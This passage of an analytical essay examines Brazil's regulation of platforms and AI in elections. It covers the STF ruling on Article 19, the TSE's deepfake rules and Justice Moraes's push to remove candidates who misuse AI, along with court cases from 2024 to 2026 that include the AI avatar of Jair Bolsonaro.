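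In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote because the rapporteur's text was unfinished and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July the vote had been delayed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Brazil therefore had the TSE's AI rules during the 2026 campaign, including Resolution 23.732/2024, but no general AI law.

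### What the STF changed instead

On 26 June 2025 the STF ruled by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional. Moraes voted with the majority. He argued that platforms which choose what people see should answer for it as other media companies do.

Under the new rule, a platform can be liable once it ignores a complaint, whereas under the old article it was liable only after it ignored a court order. Ramalho (2026) explains in *Moraes analisará decreto de Lula contestado por risco de censura* that anyone can make the complaint. Platforms also have a duty of care for the most serious material, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and crimes against the democratic state, and can be liable for a "systemic failure" to remove it at once. The court presumed liability for paid advertisements and for content distributed by bot networks.

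This is close to the landlord's position after he learns of the laboratory, except that a complaint may be mistaken. A company risks paying damages if it leaves up an illegal post but usually risks only an angry user if it deletes a lawful one, so it will be tempted to delete when in doubt.

The ruling may do less about political deepfakes than one would expect. As adopted in 2025, it kept the court-order requirement for offences against a person's honour, a category that would include many fake videos of candidates, and it left the TSE's election rules in place. A candidate whose voice has been cloned would still mostly depend on the electoral courts.

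Moraes defended the ruling at the Lisbon forum the following week, where he showed images of 8 January and again said that the internet in Brazil was not a lawless land. *As redes têm lado, afirma Moraes* (Campos, 2025) reports his argument there that the networks "have a side", with religious, economic and political preferences. He developed the point in June 2026, when he voted to reject appeals against the ruling. Abrão quotes him as saying that nobody requires the networks to be neutral, but that since they take positions, they should face the same control as anyone who commits crimes. This argument counters a company's claim that it only passively carries content, but it doesn't show that the company knew about a particular post.

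At the Lisbon forum that same month, Moraes argued that no economic activity affecting billions of people had ever gone unregulated. That is a fair argument against having no rules at all, but Brazil already had many by then. In May 2026, President Lula had issued two decrees that put the national data protection agency in charge of supervising platforms. One gives platforms two hours after a complaint to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The Portugal Post reports that the new rules also ban AI tools for making such images. The clearest rule on synthetic content in this package therefore addresses sexual abuse rather than elections.

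### The objections, and how Moraes answers them

Critics most often accuse Moraes of censorship. *O novo ataque de Moraes à liberdade de expressão na internet* (2026), an editorial in the conservative newspaper Gazeta do Povo, accepts several of his premises: some influencers talk about everything without knowing anything, and algorithms feed people more of what they already like. But it says he has turned these facts into a straw man, and it calls his position authoritarian and paternalist because it assumes citizens can't tell truth from falsehood. Its best example is from October 2022, when the TSE, with Moraes's support, acted against material it accepted was true, on the theory that the material as a whole created "informational disorder". This is hard to reconcile with his assurance in Lisbon that nobody wants to define what is true.

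The objection is weaker for deepfakes. A court can often establish that a recording is fake without judging anyone's opinions, and good sense is of limited help to voters when the evidence is fabricated.

Moraes usually replies that freedom of expression is not "freedom of aggression". In the order against X, he relied on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. He also relied on the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who allowed punishment for words that create a "clear and present danger".

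Mill and Holmes support Moraes less than he suggests. Mill defended the expression of false opinions, and his example of punishable speech was stirring up an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Holmes wrote his phrase in a 1919 ruling that upheld the conviction of a man who had distributed leaflets against the military draft. In 1969 the US Supreme Court adopted a much narrower test, which protects even advocacy of lawbreaking unless it aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Brazil is free to draw the line elsewhere, as many democracies do, but these authorities fit the incitement of 8 January better than disinformation in general.

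A second complaint concerns the power of one judge. The STF opened its first inquiry into false news in 2019 without a request from prosecutors, and put Moraes in charge. X objected that his orders to block accounts were secret, and two of the country's main newspapers published editorials criticising some of the suspensions. The sociologist Celso Rocha de Barros, quoted by Global Voices, replied that the other justices could have reversed Moraes's decisions and never did. A panel of the court unanimously upheld the suspension of X, so it is misleading to describe it as the act of one man. But the panel voted after the suspension had taken effect, and other justices' agreement with Moraes does not make a secret order easier for the affected user to contest.

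Other critics say the courts and the government are doing Congress's job. Those challenging Lula's decrees argue that the STF itself had left it to Congress to define the platforms' duties and choose a supervisor, as Ramalho reports. Moraes, who has called for rules like these for years, is the rapporteur in one of the challenges.

Moraes answers that he has asked Congress to legislate, and that in the meantime judges must decide the cases people bring them. He sees the stalled bills as a missed opportunity. His critics can reply that a chamber makes a choice when it declines to pass a bill, and that Congress had already chosen a rule when it wrote Article 19. The second point is stronger because the STF had to override an existing law, although striking down unconstitutional laws is part of its job.

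The United States has applied a different kind of pressure, with sanctions on Moraes and 50% tariffs on Brazilian exports. According to The Portugal Post, President Donald Trump justified the tariffs in 2025 by pointing to hundreds of Brazilian court orders against American platforms, which he called secret and illegal censorship. The US government later withdrew many of the tariffs. Moraes has told the companies that those who do business in Brazil must follow Brazilian law. That is a good answer to Trump on jurisdiction too, but it doesn't explain why so many of the orders had to be secret.

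## How does Moraes want candidates who misuse AI to be punished?

Moraes wants candidates who misuse AI to lose their registration or, if they have already won, their office. Brazil's electoral rules have included that penalty since 27 February 2024, when the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) adopted Resolution 23.732/2024. Moraes was the court's president and Justice Cármen Lúcia was the rapporteur.

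### What the rules allow and what they forbid

Campaigns may use AI if they disclose it. Under the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024), whoever is responsible for an advertisement must state prominently that the content is fabricated or manipulated, and name the technology. An audio piece must open with the notice, a still image needs a watermark, and a leaflet needs the notice on every page with AI content. The resolution exempts touch-ups to sound or picture quality and the common montage that puts a candidate and a supporter in one photograph. A campaign may run a chatbot but may not present it as the candidate.

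The resolution bans deepfakes even when they are labeled. The ban covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters someone's image or voice to help or harm a candidacy, whether the person is alive, dead or invented, and even if they gave permission. A separate clause bans fabricated or manipulated content that spreads plainly false facts and could upset the balance of the race.

The text prescribes *cassação*, the removal of the politician, for a breach of either ban. It classes the breach as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, which are long-standing grounds for removal in Brazil. Removal normally requires a separate suit for abuse, in which judges weigh how serious the circumstances were, although the wording makes it sound automatic. An ordinary complaint about an advertisement leads to a takedown and a fine, which the 1997 elections law sets at 5,000 to 30,000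 reais.

Once platforms find plainly false content that threatens the integrity of the election, or a user reports it, they must stop promoting it and cut off access without waiting for a judge. During the election period, they share liability if they fail to immediately take down certain material, including unlabelled AI content and hate speech. The TSE imposed these duties sixteen months before the STF loosened Article 19 of the Marco Civil.

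The TSE amended the rules in March 2026, after Moraes had left the court. *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) added the "technological silence" around election day, which covers only new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure. This is narrower than Toffoli's description. AI-made "voters" who imitate nobody seem to fall outside it, though the general deepfake ban may cover them. The amendment also forbids AI providers from recommending candidates, even when a user asks, and requires platforms to file plans for limiting electoral risks. Souza (2026) reports in *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* that the TSE later loosened the draft requirements for those plans and moved many of the decisions to its president.

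### The warning of February 2024

The day after the TSE adopted the resolution, Moraes said that candidates who used AI to harm opponents and "twist the meaning of information in order to win the elections" would lose their registration or mandate. Grattan's Reuters report, *Brazil Justice Moraes warns political candidates not to use AI against opponents*, dates the court's vote to a Tuesday and the warning to the Wednesday. JURIST's *Brazil electoral authority warns against employing artificial intelligence in electoral campaigning* puts both a day later. The resolution is dated 27 February, which was a Tuesday, so Reuters is almost certainly right and Moraes spoke on 28 February.

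Moraes was talking about attacks on opponents. The resolution also covers flattering deepfakes, such as an invented endorsement, and that difference became important in 2026.

### Why a fine is too weak

Moraes wants candidates who misuse AI to lose their registration or their office. According to the Folhapress story on MidiaNews, he thought that risk could change a candidate's calculation, while a fine would deter less. "What is left?" he asked. "Cancel the registration or cancel the mandate." By August 2026 he had no seat on the electoral court and could only predict what its judges would do. He said that if candidates tried AI-boosted disinformation on the eve of the vote, "isso vai dar cassação" ("that will lead to *cassação*", the loss of registration or office).

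The reasoning is that a well-funded campaign can treat a fine of 30,000 reais as one more expense, whereas *cassação* denies the candidate the office.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose a candidate has a 45% chance of winning, and a fake released on the last night would raise it to 50%. Let *p* be the chance that the courts catch a candidate who cheats and wins, and take the office away. The chance of winning and keeping the office is then 0.50 × (1 − *p*), which drops below 0.45 once *p* exceeds 10%, so above that point the fake hurts the candidate's chances. A fine deters far less, because even a candidate who was certain to pay the maximum of 30,000 reais would gain from the fake if the office were worth more than 600,000 reais to them (30,000 ÷ 0.05).

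But the 10% threshold depends heavily on who is cheating. For an outsider whose chances would go from 5% to 10%, the courts would have to succeed half the time to deter cheating. *Cassação* therefore deters favourites much better than outsiders. The eight-year bar on running again, which courts can add, helps deter outsiders because it also punishes candidates who cheat and lose.

### Who made the fake?

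Even a one-in-ten chance of removal may be hard to achieve, because the courts have a lot to prove. Coura, Liz and Gomes (2026), three specialists in electoral law, complain in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the rules push trials towards whether someone used AI and away from whether the content was false and harmful. They also point out that the labelling article and the deepfake ban use the same verbs (create, replace, alter), so each side can pick the article that suits it.

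The 2026 amendment helps with the technical part of proving manipulation. If manipulation is too hard for the complainant to prove, a judge may require the defendant to show how AI was used in the production and that the information is true. Courts may also bring in experts from universities. According to a lawyer Souza interviewed, HeyGen and ElevenLabs, which sell video and voice clones, have agreed to exchange information with the TSE. That will help trace careless people, but not those who run their own software.

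These punishments require an identifiable defendant, but supporters can post a fake from throwaway accounts, with or without the candidate's knowledge. On 21 October 2026, four days before the presidential runoff, Nunes Marques suspended posts against Lula's campaign, which had cited 32 profiles with artificial content, according to Agência Brasil's *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026). A judge can suspend a post without knowing who wrote it, but removing a candidate requires some link between the candidate and the fake.

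Brazilian law offers a way around this because courts can remove a candidate who benefited from serious abuse, even if the candidate took no part in it. Luís Antônio da Silva Filho, an electoral lawyer, mentions this penalty for the most serious cases in Correio Braziliense's *TSE contra a desinformação* (2026). But it gives a campaign a reason to make a deepfake that praises its rival, release it anonymously, and sue to have the rival removed. Judges would probably have to require evidence that the candidate at least knew about the fake, which would lower *p* again.

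Delay matters less for *cassação* than for takedowns, because a court can cancel a mandate after the vote, but the winner holds office in the meantime. In October 2021 the TSE removed Fernando Francischini, a state deputy from Paraná, for falsely claiming in a broadcast on election day in 2018 that voting machines were rigged. So the court has been willing to impose the penalty for disinformation, even when it didn't involve AI. The ruling came three years after the broadcast, when Francischini had already served well over half his term.

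Another objection is that a few judges would be undoing the choice of thousands or millions of people. When a court removes an elected mayor, governor or president, Brazilian law normally requires a new election, so voters choose the replacement. In a companion resolution, the TSE (2024) told courts to certify, at the start of such a suit, what share of the votes they might annul. Still, Moraes's argument about free choice also counts against the penalty. A fake that swayed 1% of voters interfered with their choice, but annulling the result sets aside the votes of people who never saw it. The penalty is easiest to defend when the race was close and the candidate ordered the fake.

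### What the courts did in 2024 and 2026

The penalties in the reported cases have been much milder than the threats. One 2024 case involved Evandro Leitão of Lula's Workers' Party, who was elected mayor of Fortaleza by less than a percentage point. A judge imposed a fine over a deepfake on a social network, the regional court overturned the fine, and the TSE reinstated it. On 8 May, about a year and a half after the election, the TSE (2026) unanimously rejected Leitão's appeal.

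The TSE held that a deepfake breaks the rule even if no one proves that it could mislead voters. The courts had found a deepfake, yet the winner of a very close race faced only a fine. The case was an ordinary complaint about an advertisement rather than a suit for abuse, so the fine doesn't prove that the judges were lenient, but other candidates will have noticed it.

Coura and colleagues write that Tabata Amaral's campaign in São Paulo first used a deepfake, then replaced it with a video made using a technique the rules did not ban. The suit against it failed, which they blame partly on how the lawyers presented the case and partly on the court's analysis. They describe cases in Guarulhos and Búzios as very similar.

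The number of suits had grown by 2026. The TSE's decision on what counts as a deepfake could affect more than 50 of them, including some over invented polls and simulated endorsements, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).

The reporting on these cases mentions nobody who lost a candidacy or an office over AI. A local court may have removed someone without the national press noticing, and suits over the October 2026 election could still succeed. But candidates that year had little reason to think *p* was close to 10%.

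### The AI Bolsonaro at the party convention

The most prominent dispute began on 25 July 2026, when the Liberal Party nominated Flávio Bolsonaro for president and showed its convention the AI avatar of his father. The avatar opened with a disclaimer that it was a simulation and "not me". It then said that an arbitrary decision had put Jair Bolsonaro in prison and asked voters to support Flávio, according to RedeTV!'s *Moraes dá 48h para Bolsonaro explicar gravação manipulada em evento do PL* (2026).

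Moraes gave Jair Bolsonaro's lawyers 48 hours to say whether their client had authorised it. He did so as the judge supervising Bolsonaro's sentence for the attempted coup, which the former president was serving under house arrest on humanitarian grounds. Moraes had already barred him from using social media, even through other people. After Flávio published a letter from his father, Moraes extended the ban to political messages by any means.

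Moraes wrote that if Bolsonaro had agreed to the video, he would have committed a serious new breach and could be sent back to a closed prison. If he had not agreed, Flávio and the party would have disrespected the court's order and might have broken the deepfake ban.

The lawyers replied that Bolsonaro had not authorised the video and could not have done so, because Moraes had suspended his visits on 17 July. They added that his sons had used his public image for years without objection from him. José Jance Marques, a lawyer who researches AI, told Souza that nobody could have made the avatar without Bolsonaro, since cloning services require the person to read out phrases live. This is weak evidence, because other software has no such check and there is plenty of footage of a former president. Press accounts record no decision by Moraes on the lawyers' answer.

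Jornal de Brasília reported that three TSE members saw the order as interference, and they were right about half of it. The judge who supervises a sentence decides whether the prisoner has obeyed its terms, but whether a party's video is a deepfake is a question for the TSE, where Lula's coalition had filed a suit. Moraes also described the offence as linking a person to a candidate without that person's express authorisation, whereas the electoral resolution bans deepfakes even with authorisation.

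Senator Sergio Moro, a former judge who broke with Bolsonaro in 2020 and later returned to his camp, also attacked the order. Caniato (2026), in *Ex-juiz, Sergio Moro ataca a Justiça para defender Jair Bolsonaro*, quotes Moro's phrase "ministro da execução penal", roughly "the justice who enforces sentences". The phrase accurately describes Moraes's role, and that role is the best defence of his question to the lawyers.

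Admar Gonzaga, a former member of the TSE, saw nothing illegal in the video itself because he thought it was not meant to influence voters, according to Amorim's *Os argumentos de um ex-ministro do TSE que não vê ilegalidade* (2026). That is hard to believe, because the video asked people to back a presidential candidate. Jornal de Brasília's *Usar IA para fazer campanha é lícito* (2026) reported that Nunes Marques said AI in campaigns was a problem only if it offended someone. His view is close to Moraes's 2024 warning, which was also about harm to opponents, but it leaves out the resolution's ban on deepfakes that help a candidate.

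### The ban the TSE considered

Two weeks later Nunes Marques seemed to have toughened his position. On 10 August, Portal AZ's *TSE avalia proibir uso de inteligência artificial em campanhas* (2026) reported that the TSE's leadership was weighing a ban on using AI to make campaign videos, and that he had signalled support for the ban to aides and allies.

The court ruled otherwise on 1 September, deciding that AI content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to simulate a genuine recording, according to Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026). Other AI content stays legal if the campaign labels it and it doesn't spread falsehoods.

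The judges also voted four to three to reject the coalition's urgent request against the Bolsonaro video. Nunes Marques wrote the winning opinion. The majority held that streaming a party convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement made there into early campaign advertising. Meio News reports that the judges voted separately, five to two, that the deepfake ban covers only electoral advertising, whereas AP's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) links the five-to-two vote to the definition of a deepfake.

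The new definition is in tension with the Fortaleza decision from May, though the two are compatible because a recording can look real and still fool nobody. Defendants can now argue that their fake was not realistic enough to meet the definition. The people behind a video as crude as the one of Macri could try this argument in Brazil, although the ban on spreading false facts would still apply to them.

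The ruling came eleven days after Moraes, speaking at the law school, promised *cassação*. It kept the penalty but narrowed the range of videos that can trigger it. The realistic fakes he warned about are still illegal if a campaign uses them as advertising.
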